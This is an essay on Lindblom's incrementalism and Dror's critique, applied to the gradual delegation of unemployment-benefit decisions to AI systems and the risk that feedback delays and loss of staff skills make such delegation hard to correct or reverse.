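# Muddling through and fast, irreversible change driven by AI

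## The dispute over small steps and what AI adds to it

Muddling through, which political scientists also call incrementalism, means making small changes to existing policy, then repeating and correcting them as results come in. In its classic defense, *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom argued that nobody can weigh every goal and consequence of a complex policy in advance, so an administrator does better to change a little, watch, and change again. Yehezkel Dror replied in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that this works only while existing policies give tolerable results and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Artificial intelligence could break the method if people hand over work and decisions to it faster than institutions can notice and correct mistakes, or if a change becomes impossible to undo before anyone sees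 its effects.

### An unemployment office and its AI system

A state unemployment office with a backlog could hand work to AI in small steps. An adjudicator reads what a claimant and a former employer say about why a job ended, sends them both follow-up questions, and decides whether the law entitles the claimant to benefits. At first, an AI system drafts the questions and the adjudicator edits them. A year later, the system also recommends a decision. Later still, it decides the plain cases alone, and staff see only the hard ones. Each step is a small change from the one before and shortens the queue, and the manager can tell anyone who worries that the office can easily switch back to the old procedure.

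This is AI delegation, which means handing AI systems tasks or decisions that people used to handle. The office is imaginary, but real agencies are at each of these stages. In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues built and tested a system that drafts the follow-up questions (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Nevada's employment agency has been preparing a Google system for appeals against benefit decisions. Fortune (2024) described a plan for the system to summarize transcripts and evidence and recommend approval or denial, with a person making the final decision. According to a later article in The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing record, checks Nevada law and issues a ruling, which a human referee must sign. It is hard to tell whether the design changed or only the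 wording. Either way, the referee goes from writing a ruling to approving one, while officials still describe the decision as human. Kansas has gone furthest, with machines now handling "auto-adjudication" while workers focus on the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

These are different states at different points, so they don't prove that drafting leads to deciding. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) treat the points as separate choices. They list nine uses of AI in benefit claims, from collecting documents into one file, through translation, error checks and flagging suspected fraud, to making full decisions without human review. They argue that safeguards should grow with the system's autonomy, and that heavy procedure for every use would block harmless improvements. That seems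 right about any one use, but it doesn't settle what happens when an office moves along the range a little at a time, with a good reason for every move.

The tools are changing as well. At the end of 2026 more than a billion people use AI. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long, many-step tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 Google began previewing agents that government offices can use to check an applicant's tax forms, leases and pay statements for mismatches. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* reports that employees still make the consequential decisions. An office that adopts this division of work is adopting it for a tool that may be much more capable next year.

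### Late feedback and slow correction

The manager's reassurance about the switch depends partly on the feedback delay, the time between a step and the moment its effects can be seen. Michigan's labor department deployed a model in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues write that it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. Martin and colleagues cite a press report of the total from December 2016. The people accused found out much sooner, but for an outsider judging the whole system, the delay may have been as long as three years.

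Even prompt feedback can mislead. The Colorado team ran a randomized trial on real past cases, in which the agency's quality reviewers judged questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators using the model, and by adjudicators working unaided. Examiners rated the system highly, and its questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But adjudicators who used it did no better, and were no faster, than colleagues in the same trial who had no AI help, though it may have made different adjudicators' work more alike. An agency that compared the new tool only with its own past work would have counted the step a success. This is a particular problem for incrementalism, because Lindblom's administrator learns mainly from the results of earlier steps.

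Institutional response time is the time an institution takes to notice a problem, decide on a correction and put the correction into force. Acting on a problem can take years even when the problem is obvious. When the pandemic hit, the Kansas labor department was running on 1970s technology, and calls rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day. The replacement system still took 29 months to build, PYMNTS reports.

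Reversibility means how far and how quickly people can restore an earlier state, and how much money and effort that takes. People can easily overrate it in the unemployment office, because the software is easy to remove but the old procedure depended mostly on people who knew how to do it. Those people learn slowly. Magesh and colleagues mention a California adjudicator who was still called "the new guy" after 17 years. If the office stops training adjudicators while the system handles the plain cases, it will still be able to turn the system off after it has nobody left to do the work. The eventual result is lock-in, a state in which reversal is impossible, or so expensive or difficult that nobody able to do it will.

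### Speed and irreversibility

Some invented figures show how the quantities fit together. Suppose the office takes a new step every six months, the effects of a step show after eighteen months, and a correction takes another twelve. The correction to the first step then comes into force after thirty months, just as the office takes its fifth further step. In general, the number of further steps taken before the first correction is roughly

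(feedback delay + response time) ÷ interval between steps.

When that number is large, the office is delegating faster than it can correct mistakes. Wrong denials may have gone up, but the office has made six changes and can't easily tell which one is responsible. It can still go back, but only after many people have lost money they were owed, and perhaps after undoing the wrong change first.

Lock-in depends on a different comparison. Correction comes too late whenever

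feedback delay + response time > time until lock-in.

The interval between steps is not a factor here. If the last experienced adjudicators leave after twenty-four months, a correction that arrives at thirty months is six months late, even if the office took only one step.

The speed of a change doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. An office can put a chatbot on its website one weekend and take it down the next. It might also lose its skilled staff to ordinary retirement over fifteen years, with no single departure seeming important enough to discuss, and be unable to recover. A slow pace helps only if someone uses the time to check what is changing.

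Speed and lock-in also need different remedies. An agency can handle speed by spacing its steps further apart, or by learning the results and reacting sooner. To avoid lock-in, it has to remain able to reverse its steps, for instance by having people continue to decide some cases by hand. Martin and colleagues recommend a practice called "human alongside the loop," which helps a little with both problems. The agency regularly draws a random sample of the system's outputs and has staff analyze them, which measures errors and maintains the staff's expertise.

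Speed can make changes harder to reverse. Six changes built on top of each other are usually harder to undo than one, so an office that adds new changes before correcting earlier ones may have less time to fix them before they are locked in.

Leaving things as they are can do harm that is just as irreversible. States paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60 percent when applications surged. Martin and colleagues also report that nearly half of the food-stamp denials of 2022 rested on a wrong human decision or lacked proper notice, and that tens of thousands of veterans have died while waiting for their applications for care to be approved. Lindblom's method is attractive because it lets an agency start fixing such problems without first proving that it understands everything, but it is unclear whether the agency can still find out in time that a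 fix was a mistake.

### Policy steps and adoption steps

"Small steps" can mean two quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

A policy step is a decision by a government or one of its agencies to make a small change to a rule, program or budget. Whoever makes the decision can look at the result and revise it. Nevada's officials took such a step when they approved the Google contract in August 2024, and they have since acted much as Lindblom would have wished. The contract required the system to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, found that it sometimes referred to the wrong law or failed to gather information from all the documents, and delayed the launch to fix both faults. It also dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing that did not deliver what it had promised.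 Officials made each of these corrections before the systems handled a live case, when corrections are easiest to make.

An adoption step is a decision by a firm, an office or an individual to use AI for one more thing. Someone makes each of these decisions, but nobody decides what they add up to. Nevada will have such steps too, within the same program. The agency estimates that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person without it needs anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. The human check adds ten to thirty minutes. On a simple appeal, checking the ruling can therefore take longer than the whole job used to, which gives every referee with a full calendar a reason to check a bit less. No official has to approve that. State senator Skip Daly described the worry to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Daly made this prediction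 before the launch, and the referees may prove it wrong. But if they do start to check less, there will be no decision that anyone could later reverse.

The two kinds of step also move at different speeds. Another Nevada senator, Dina Neal, sponsored a bill to increase state oversight of AI. It failed, and Neal plans to bring it back at the next legislative session, two years after the first attempt. The agency, by contrast, expected to have the appeals tool running within weeks. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* notes that citizens have long found incremental government sluggish. Lindblom thought this was an acceptable drawback, but it seems harder to justify when AI changes faster than the government trying to steer it.

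The strongest warning about gradual AI development mostly concerns adoption steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that don't, and that similar pressures act on states and on culture. Many ordinary decisions to adopt AI could then add up to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over society's main systems, without any machine seizing power or anybody choosing the outcome. They add that AI may develop much faster than regulators can adapt, so their argument includes both speed and irreversibility, the two ways muddling through can fail. They are describing structural change, which is a change in how the economy, the state or culture works as a whole, rather than the effect of one product or decision. One unemployment office adopting an AI system would not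 qualify, but it would be structural change if most offices had one, employers and claimants wrote to them through AI systems of their own, and hardly anyone still learned to decide a claim.

The gradual spread of AI therefore does not show that society is muddling through in Lindblom's sense. Incrementalism is a method, and it requires somebody to watch results, compare them and be able to change course. A company that adopts AI gets feedback on its own costs and sales, but not on what a million such adoptions do to tax revenue, the supply of trained people or the public's influence over its government. Still, the lack of a central planner is not a decisive objection by itself, since Lindblom thought that many separate parties, each guarding its own interest, often correct one another better than a planner would. It is harder to say whether they could still do so after handing much of their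 own work to AI, which Lindblom had no reason to consider in 1959.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence is uneven. Theoretical arguments can identify the conditions small steps need to work and describe a way they could fail, but can't show how likely that failure is. Formal models can show, given their assumptions, how late feedback has to be before correction stops working. Laboratory experiments show how people actually cope with delayed results, but usually in tasks much simpler than governing.

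The history of budgets and hazardous technologies shows whether governments really moved by small steps, and whether trial and error caught serious mistakes in time. This evidence comes from real institutions under pressure, but none of the older technologies could take over making decisions. Measurements of AI use and lawmaking allow a direct comparison of their speeds, but the number of people using AI is a poor guide to how much they have handed over to it.

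The cases most relevant to lock-in are those in which someone tried to take a task back from an AI system. They are a skewed sample, because a case usually becomes known only when somebody noticed the failure and had the power to act on it. Most current proposals for keeping steps correctable have little or no track record yet.

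## How muddling through is meant to work

Lindblom's 1959 article starts with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation, and takes this person through the job twice.

On the first attempt, the administrator follows the method textbooks recommend. They list every value the policy could affect, such as full employment, reasonable business profit, protecting small savings and avoiding a stock market crash, and decide how much of each they would trade for a given amount of any other. Then they set out every possible policy, from strict central control without prices or markets to no public controls at all. They use price theory to compare the policies' effects and choose the one that yields the most of what people value. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts again from fundamentals each time. It is a form of synoptic analysis, the attempt to weigh all goals, options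 and consequences before choosing.

On the second attempt, the administrator sets a simple goal of keeping prices level, while also considering a few others such as full employment. They ignore most other values and don't try to rank the ones they keep. They compare the few policies that come to mind, most of them familiar from earlier arguments, and judge them mainly by the results of similar small steps in the past. They pick one, expect it to work only partly, and soon repeat the process. Lindblom called this the branch method, because it builds outward from the present position, or more formally, successive limited comparisons.

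Lindblom thought that nobody can carry out the root method for complex problems. The US federal budget of the time filled 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings on it filled many thousands more. He quoted with approval Charles Hitch of RAND, the policy research corporation known for its mathematical analysis. Hitch wrote that mathematical models could capture most of what matters to traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but an almost trivial share of what matters to a major foreign-policy decision. In Lindblom's view, officials who claim to have considered everything have left things out by accident, while those who use the branch method choose what to leave out.

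AI would ease one of Lindblom's two difficulties, the volume of material, since a current model can read a 2,000-page budget in minutes. The other difficulty is that people want different things. Reading more cannot establish how much inflation a retired saver should accept so that someone else can find a job.

### Choosing without settling the goals first

Even an official with nobody to argue with has trouble ranking goals in advance. One of Lindblom's examples is an administrator who must find new homes for the tenants of buildings that are about to be demolished. The administrator wants to empty the buildings quickly, but also to find decent accommodation, avoid trouble with neighborhoods that don't want an influx, and persuade people instead of forcing them. How much goodwill to give up for speed depends on how much of each the agency already has. For example, a popular agency that is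 a year behind schedule should probably hurry.

The administrator can compare two actual plans. Suppose both would house the tenants equally well, but one would clear the buildings a month sooner and the other would cause less friction with the neighbors. The administrator then only has to decide whether saving a month is worth the extra friction. The administrator chooses between the values by choosing a plan, which is why Lindblom described ends and means as intertwined.

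Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, added that policy-makers expect to learn what they value by pursuing it, and tend to think that, in the long run, policies shape objectives about as much as objectives shape policies. This seems true of most people, but it causes trouble for a method that depends on noticing mistakes. Referees who are used to producing a ruling in five minutes may come to regard one that takes three hours as bad service, and to accept as normal decisions they would once have called careless. Lindblom would call this learning, and sometimes it is. But people who judge each change by comparing it with the present position can't tell learning from drift, because the present position moves too.

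The economist Abram Bergson, commenting in the same volume, doubted that anyone could compare even modest alternatives without fairly firm commitments about values. A small government program changes what firms produce and what households can buy, and an official has to value those changes. Bergson also pointed out that choices tend to recur, which limits how far a rational person's values can shift from one to the next. The objection is reasonable, and fixed standards would help reveal drift, but this is little help to an agency whose members disagree about what the standards should be.

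When people can't agree on goals, Lindblom's test of a good policy was whether they could agree on the policy itself. For example, a common explanation of why Congress agreed to extend old-age pensions was that liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programs, while conservatives wanted to reduce union pressure for private pension plans. Neither side had to persuade the other to share its goal. In 1961 Lindblom added that voluntary agreement is enough only when each party has worked out the costs from its own point of view. But people can count only the costs they foresee. If the main cost of a step appears eight years later, everyone may have agreed to it in good faith, but their agreement is poor evidence that it was wise.

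### Leaving out consequences and theory

Administrators using the branch method simplify analysis first by considering only policies close to the present one. They then have to study only how the alternatives differ from each other and from current policy. Lindblom thought this was realistic as well as convenient, because democracies rarely make larger changes. For example, both American parties favored unemployment compensation but argued about the level of benefits.

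Muddling through also ignores some important consequences, which Lindblom admitted might look like a shocking defect. His example was an official designing a soil program for farmers. A change in farm incomes might affect how many people move to cities, which might affect family ties and, in turn, the demand for social security and the taxes that pay for it. It might also affect crop prices abroad and relations with other governments. Nobody can trace all these effects, so the official considers a few and ignores the rest.

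The official can also make so narrow a comparison with little theory. Lindblom pointed out that no one had a theory of juvenile delinquency good enough to predict how schools, housing, jobs and policing would together affect it. But someone choosing between two similar court procedures for young offenders could look at how procedures like them had worked. Economic theory was often too coarse to help. It could predict that an economy without money or prices would misallocate resources, which administrators did not need to know, but it could not predict the effects of a particular limit on company mergers.

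This argument is good when the record is long and the new step resembles earlier ones. Offices that now let AI decide simple unemployment claims have a shorter record. They can study earlier automation, including Michigan's disastrous fraud model, but those systems were much less capable and did narrower jobs. Dror's objection to muddling through starts from this kind of gap between past experience and new methods.

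Lindblom listed other weaknesses. The method has no built-in way to protect every important value, and it can lead officials to overlook an excellent policy because no past step points toward it. To reduce the second problem, Lindblom wanted agencies to hire some people whose careers had followed different chains of policy, or who had different professional backgrounds and interests, so that parts of an agency could watch other parts. This advice seems relevant to AI delegation. The Colorado trial found signs that an AI drafting tool might make different adjudicators' work more alike, so an office where everyone relies on the same tool may have fewer independent watchers than employees.

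### Four reasons why small steps avoid lasting mistakes

The Pentagon buys weapons in roughly the opposite way. Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) complains that once a program passes the Milestone B checkpoint, officials are supposed to have settled its requirements, maintenance plan and lifetime cost, as though no uncertainty remained. After that, almost any change is acceptable if it looks like a technical or cost problem. Even with a complete plan, officials may not know how a program will turn out. The post suggests that they would probably not have approved the F-35 fighter in 2001 if they had known how it would go.

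The post contrasts this with the passage where Lindblom gives four reasons why a series of small changes avoids "serious lasting mistakes." Lindblom did not say how far each reason depends on quick results or on the ability to undo a step, but this can be worked out.

| Lindblom's reason | Must results arrive promptly? | Must the step be reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Past steps give knowledge of what similar steps will probably do | Yes, at least for the earlier steps | No |
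| Nobody has to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step has to be final | Less than for the other reasons | Yes, or at least open to repair |
| Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one | Yes | No |
| Officials can often remedy a past error fairly quickly | Yes | Yes, or at least open to repair |

Late results interfere most with testing predictions. An administrator who takes the next step before the effects of the last one appear can't test what they predicted about it. They may not notice this, because some result nearly always comes early, such as a shorter queue, which doesn't measure how many denials were wrong.

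Lindblom wrote that people can fix errors faster with small steps than with "more distinct steps widely spaced in time," so he counted close spacing as an advantage. But close spacing helps only when the results of each step arrive before the next step, which they did not in the imaginary unemployment office.

Slow feedback is less of a problem for the other advantage of muddling through, which is that officials don't have to predict the distant future. An official can choose not to forecast the world of 2040 however slowly results arrive. But this only makes sense while later steps can undo or offset the current one. If a step has lasting effects that later steps can't undo or offset, the official needed the forecast before taking it, even if they didn't intend the step to be final.

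Three of the four reasons weaken when feedback is slow, and the other weakens when steps are hard to undo. This doesn't refute Lindblom, who wrote that an administrator can "often" remedy errors quickly and was comparing small steps with attempts at comprehensive planning. A planner who takes one large, irreversible step based on a bad forecast is worse off than an administrator who takes a small one.

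### Watchdogs and a highway program

Ignoring important consequences would be reckless if nobody else looked after them. Lindblom's answer was partisan mutual adjustment, in which many semi-independent parties coordinate without a central planner by bargaining with, persuading and reacting to one another. "Almost every interest has its watchdog," Lindblom wrote in 1959. These watchdogs can repair damage done by another agency, or anticipate and prevent it. Lindblom pointed out that no part of the US government had a comprehensive view of income distribution, yet a policy of sorts emerged from the dealings of farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and agencies for housing, health and highways. Lindblom later called such policies "resultants" because they happen more than they are decided on.

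The 1961 chapter gives a more detailed example. A president and some advisers agree on a much larger highway program to support national defense, ease traffic and promote economic development. They don't consider its effects on the balance of federal money between states, toll road profits, deaths in car accidents, the homes and parks in the way, or church attendance.

When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities speak up for some of these neglected interests. They and the president can agree on changes to the program without adopting each other's goals. Other groups wait until Congress is well into its work, or put pressure on the officials who later carry out the program. Years afterwards, church leaders notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. They may never connect the lower attendance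 with the highway program, and Lindblom thought they didn't need to.

The adjustment can take several forms. In what Lindblom called atomistic adjustment, the highway planners ignore wildlife conservationists, who then have to plan around the new roads. In deferential adjustment, the planners avoid anything that would hurt a particular group, perhaps because they accept that the matter is the group's business or fear its response. Strategic adjustment covers persuasion, threats, promises, alliances and direct obstruction. The Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau, for example, exchanged promises to produce a joint plan for the Missouri River. In all these forms, decisions affect one another without anyone having to understand the whole, much as prices coordinate buyers and sellers.

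Critics of small steps can forget that correcting a mistake doesn't always require undoing it. The church leaders, for example, can offer services at other times and leave the highway where it is. But when homes have been demolished, money can help the former residents but can't restore the neighborhood. Whether a watchdog can act ten years late to protect against a loss depends on whether that loss can still be repaired.

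Lindblom was relaxed about such delays. The chapter allows that nobody may act to protect a neglected value until a decade later, when the danger becomes clear, and treats this as the system working. Lindblom had already conceded in the 1959 article that one agency might destroy a value before another could act to protect it. He replied that any form of organization can lose important values, including one that tries to plan for everything. That is a fair answer to someone who favors central planning, but it isn't much help in deciding how quickly to take small steps, because going more slowly could give the second agency time to act.

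Two commentators in the 1961 volume saw other gaps. Bergson suspected that an official who neglects a consequence, trusting somebody else to raise it, might often be disappointed. Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association asked how generations not yet born could express their preferences. An organization can speak for future people, but they can't complain to it, withdraw their support or correct it when it gets their interests wrong. A watchdog therefore lacks the usual pressure from the people it represents when a loss becomes permanent before most of its victims are born.

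### Totals that nobody chooses

Lindblom also applied mutual adjustment to the choice between defense and welfare spending. A member of Congress who tries to compare the two totals may do no real calculation, in effect "leaving the mouth or the hand to make its own decision." Lindblom thought it better to compare one proposed weapon with one proposed welfare program, choose between them, and let the totals follow from such choices.

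Lindblom took this quite far, though he presented the idea as speculation. Congress might use the president's comprehensive budget as a background document instead of treating it as a strong recommendation. It could pass appropriations for a few agencies at a time throughout the year, and renew a great many expenditures automatically unless it wanted to change them. He even suggested that it might be desirable never to ask explicitly how large the overall military budget should be.

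For budgets this is at least defensible. Someone can add up the figures at the end of the year, and a later Congress can cut them. But if officials applied the same advice to AI delegation, they would judge each new use on its merits, and no one would ask how much work and judgment people had handed over in total. *Gradual Disempowerment* mainly warns about that total. AI delegation also has no equivalent of the federal accounts, so an official who wanted the total would have trouble finding it.

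In his 1961 chapter, Lindblom says that bargaining must meet certain conditions to produce good outcomes, just as a market must be reasonably competitive, but he leaves it to future research to identify them. This makes the case for mutual adjustment hard to test. When the process goes badly, a defender can say that the conditions were missing, and a critic cannot check this until someone has listed them.

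### Lindblom's restatement of 1979

Lindblom answered two decades of critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He thought that better policy-making on complex problems usually meant practicing incrementalism with much more skill, and departing from it now and then. Many of his critics assumed it meant moving away from incrementalism, toward bolder action, more complete analysis or both. Lindblom did apologize for sometimes failing to distinguish clearly between small political steps and simplified methods of analysis, and he divided incremental analysis into three kinds.

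Simple incremental analysis means considering only policies that differ a little from the present one. Disjointed incrementalism combines this with several other ways of simplifying, such as learning by trial and error, concentrating on curing ills instead of reaching ideals, and spreading the analysis among many people with different interests. Strategic analysis is broader still. It covers any thoughtful choice of shortcuts for a problem too complex to analyze completely, and it doesn't confine the analyst to small changes. A government could therefore consider a large step, such as a strict limit on some use of AI, without claiming to have analyzed it completely.

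The article also rejected the idea that small steps are necessarily slow. The speed of change, Lindblom argued, depends on the size of the steps and how often they come:

speed of change = size of step × frequency of steps.

A program that grows by 5 percent a year is 63 percent bigger after ten years, while one that expands once a decade by 50 percent is only 50 percent bigger. Small steps also tend to arouse less opposition, so politicians can take them more often. Lindblom blamed the slowness of American government on its many veto powers, which let people in several positions block a proposal. They can block small changes too, and larger ones would hardly pass more easily.

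This was a good defense against the reformers of 1979, who wanted faster change. It has an awkward side when the worry is that change is too fast to correct. If a mistake goes uncorrected until its effects have appeared and the institution has responded, then

change made before the first correction ≈ size of step × frequency × (feedback delay + response time).

Suppose the feedback delay and response time add up to thirty months. An office that hands AI another 2 percent of its cases every month will have handed over about 60 percent by then, and so will an office that hands over another 20 percent every ten months. Smaller steps give no protection if they come correspondingly more often. They do give an office more chances to stop, which helps if it knows it should stop.

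Veto powers also constrain lawmakers much more than they constrain most people who adopt AI. A bill has to get past committees, two chambers and an executive, while a manager who wants to use an AI system for one more task may not need anyone's permission. Lindblom's formula therefore explains why AI adoption outpaces policy even if companies take no bolder steps than governments.

Lindblom, incrementalism's best-known defender, recognized that small changes can transform a society before people notice. His example was bureaucratization, the gradual movement of activities into large organizations run by rules and officials. No one had to propose a bureaucratic society for one to develop. This is close to the worry about AI delegation. The example doesn't show that bureaucratization was a mistake or irreversible, and many people were glad of the pensions and public services that came with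 it. But it is difficult to say when people watching for harm should have objected.

### Where mutual adjustment fails

In his 1979 article, Lindblom made his largest concession about what he called "grand issues," such as the distribution of power and the prerogatives of corporations. He still expected competing interests to make up for much of what each neglected on ordinary issues, but he found mutual adjustment weak or absent on the grand ones. People seldom contest such arrangements, and he attributed much of the apparent consensus to indoctrination. If nearly everyone has learned to take something for granted, adding participants won't bring in anyone to question it.

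*Politics and Markets* (1977) had supplied part of the explanation. In a market economy, business executives make many of the decisions everyone else depends on, including what to produce, where to invest, whom to employ and what technology to use. Officials can forbid some things, but they generally can't order a company to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements. They also know they will be blamed if jobs disappear. Business leaders therefore have officials' attention even before they lobby. Lindblom called this their privileged position. Unions and churches can organize, campaign and donate too, but a government has less reason to fear that they will stop performing an essential economic function.

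Lindblom had been less troubled by this sort of inequality in 1961. He warned economists not to dismiss great disparities of influence as irrational, since they might have to be tolerated to keep some groups committed to constitutional democracy. By 1979 he still argued for mutual adjustment but trusted it on a narrower range of issues.

Much of AI delegation falls outside that range. Companies mostly regard it as their own business whether to buy a system, which tasks to give it and how many people to keep. The combined effect of these decisions on who holds power would also be one of Lindblom's grand issues. People do argue about AI in public, as Nevada's legislators did, so the concession doesn't settle the matter. But those legislators were debating a government program, where they have a recognized right to interfere, and it is less clear who has the standing to question a thousand private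 employers.

### Which parts have survived

Later assessments of Lindblom have been mixed. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) gives the approach only qualified support. One challenge it discusses is path dependency, the tendency of earlier choices to make some later ones much harder to make. This is a direct problem for the idea that an administrator can always adjust at the next step. A long series of small decisions provides experience, but it also produces contracts, habits and organizations built around those decisions.

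Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's criticism of synoptic analysis from the strategy he recommended in its place. The criticism has held up well, as evidence for its main premises, that individuals have limited mental capacity and that conflicting preferences shape policy, has become stronger since 1959. The strategy has fared less well. Although Lindblom's 1959 article had 8,431 citations by March 2014, Bendor, who had earlier modeled incrementalism formally, calls it "a spent intellectual force" and finds that disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a coherent way of making decisions.

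The individual parts of muddling through have done better, and Bendor lists three that are flourishing in applied fields such as computer science and operations research: searching near the current solution, adapting repeatedly, and drawing on many minds. They are often used alongside optimization, a technique people usually associate with the synoptic approach. Their success in operations research is rather unexpected, because Hitch and Lindblom had used that field to show how little formal analysis could do for large problems.

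Their success there is weaker evidence about government than it might appear. A program that searches for a better delivery route can usually score each small change at once and discard a bad one with almost no loss, but a government office may wait years to learn whether a change worked.

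## Dror's objection and the conditions small steps need

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, agreed with much of Lindblom's 1959 article and thought it described real administrators far better than the textbook method did, but he worried about its use as advice. Dror argued that staying close to past experience is sound only when present policies give broadly satisfactory results, the nature of the problems stays much the same, and so do the means of dealing with them.

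### When experience stops helping

Dror called results satisfactory when both officials and the people affected could accept them, so that a series of small improvements was good enough. Racial segregation in the United States had stopped meeting this condition. A school board that let a few more Black children into white schools each year would improve on the year before but still run a segregated system. People's values had changed, so results that officials once took for granted had become unacceptable even though the policy had not become worse. Dror thought that in such cases the risks of a radically new policy were worth taking. He took the same view of developing countries that wanted rapid growth, because small changes to the policies of their former colonial rulers would not produce it.

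When a problem is new, officials may have no current policy to compare with a slightly different one, and no results from similar steps to look up. Dror's example was the New Deal, the American government's response to the Great Depression, when many problems were so unfamiliar that policy-makers had to break with the past in most areas. Once a government has acted, it has a policy to adjust and some results to study, so Lindblom's method can start working, provided the problem doesn't then change too quickly.

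New means cause a failure that is harder to notice. An army that improves its weapons and plans a little each year, judging every change by what worked before, can end up well prepared for a war like the last one but not for the next. Its records of the last war may be accurate, but they don't cover a weapon that nobody had at the time, so the generals can compare every option on their list without noticing that the best one is missing. Dror saw the same problem wherever knowledge was advancing, for example in medicine and in education, where programmed teaching machines had recently appeared.

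Dror concluded that small steps suit stable societies, where routine is often the best policy. Lindblom had said something similar in 1958, when he limited his analysis to the United States and other well-established democracies. Dror replied that no country was stable enough any longer, including the United States. That goes too far, and Dror allows in the same article that muddling through may be valid in many areas of American policy. It makes more sense to apply the conditions to one area of policy at a time than to whole countries. A government can sensibly muddle through on old-age pensions in a year when doing so would be reckless for its air force.

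Dror also attacked Lindblom's use of agreement as the test of a good policy. A policy that everyone accepts is unlikely to be a catastrophe if they have a fair idea of what it will do, but when conditions are changing a lot, people may all agree to a catastrophic policy because none of them can foresee its effects. Lindblom had claimed that people can agree on policies more easily than on goals, and Dror thought the reverse was true under such conditions. For example, a government facing unfamiliar conditions may readily agree to raise output per person by 2 percent a year but have no shared experience to help it agree on how.

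### Inertia, and Dror's alternative

The word "inertia" in Dror's title refers to the likely effect of Lindblom's article on its readers. Dror argued that most organizations already look at as few alternatives as they can, so officials were unlikely to exhaust themselves searching for every option. The textbook method at least pushed them slightly beyond their routine, while Lindblom's theory, despite his qualifications, gave them a scientific excuse for making no effort. Dror also worried about the theory's effect on social scientists, because officials usually know the nearby options already and turn to outsiders for new ideas.

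This claim is more about psychology than logic. Dror's main evidence was that administrators and scholars had received the theory warmly, but they might have liked it because it was true. Still, people do tend to take a theory that supports their habits as permission to continue them, and Dror's complaint doesn't depend on Lindblom having intended this effect.

Dror proposed a different procedure. Officials would first clarify their values, goals and criteria, and search deliberately for new options, including in research and in experience from elsewhere. They would then estimate roughly what each option might bring and decide whether the problem called for minimum risk or for innovation. They would use Lindblom's successive limited comparisons to minimize risk. If they chose innovation, they would set a time horizon and identify the main results they expected within it, using intuition and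 available knowledge. They would also decide consciously whether the problem was important enough for a fuller analysis. The final policy would pass if the analysts agreed on it after a full and frank discussion.

The best feature of this procedure is that it makes officials choose their method deliberately. Dror's administrator has to justify taking a small step, which Lindblom's takes by default. The innovative branch is less convincing, because officials would use it when the problem or the tools are new, which is when their estimates and intuitions are least reliable. And if ignorance can lead politicians to agree on a disaster, it can lead analysts to do so too.

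### How far Lindblom answered him

Lindblom's reply, *Contexts for Change and Strategy* (1964), ran directly after Dror's article and took up less than two pages. He answered his critics at greater length in 1979, arguing among other things that frequent small steps can transform a policy faster than rare large ones.

Lindblom also returned to his old argument that nobody can analyze a complex problem completely. He compared aiming at complete analysis to trying to fly by flapping one's arms. People made progress towards flight, he observed, only after they accepted that they couldn't fly unaided and started to think about machines. His argument should become stronger when conditions change, because a comprehensive plan then needs forecasts of many unfamiliar things at once, while a small step usually needs fewer.

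But Dror and Lindblom disagreed less about complete analysis than the titles of their articles suggest. Both had called it impossible, and Dror hadn't recommended it. Lindblom seems to have recognized this, since he named Dror among those who had looked for other strategies, and he said that the valid objection to his own method was that somebody might find a better one.

Lindblom's point about speed answers part of Dror's objection. If desegregating schools through small changes would take too long, a school board could make those changes quickly. But speed doesn't help when past experience is no longer usable. An army that revises its plans every month instead of every year still has only the last war to judge them by until it fights the next one.

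Incremental politics also does not always learn much from new experience. In two footnotes to the 1979 article, Lindblom conceded that most of it was obviously poor at monitoring results and using them to correct policy, and suggested paying more attention to what policies did. He also accepted that the habit of analyzing small changes encourages timid thinking, and recommended mixing in speculative and even utopian writing, from Plato to B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. These concessions give Dror a fair amount of what he wanted, but they leave open how an official should act when past experience is irrelevant and new results are years away.

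Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke had described a limit of the method in 1963, in *A Strategy of Decision*. They sorted decisions on a grid by how large a change each one makes and how well people understand its effects. Disjointed incrementalism is for small changes that people understand poorly. Large changes that people understand poorly, such as going to war, fall in another part of the grid and have no method of their own. In practice, a crisis often prompts governments to make such changes, but it doesn't show them which changes to make. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an overview of later research, major departures from existing policy may follow crises or mass public arousal.

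To use the grid, people must be able to tell which part of it they are in. Dror's examples make it doubtful that they can, because a new weapon can turn a routine choice into a momentous one while the forms and meetings stay the same. The grid is equally hard to use when small changes add up to a large one, as they might with delegation to AI.

### Looking up from the details

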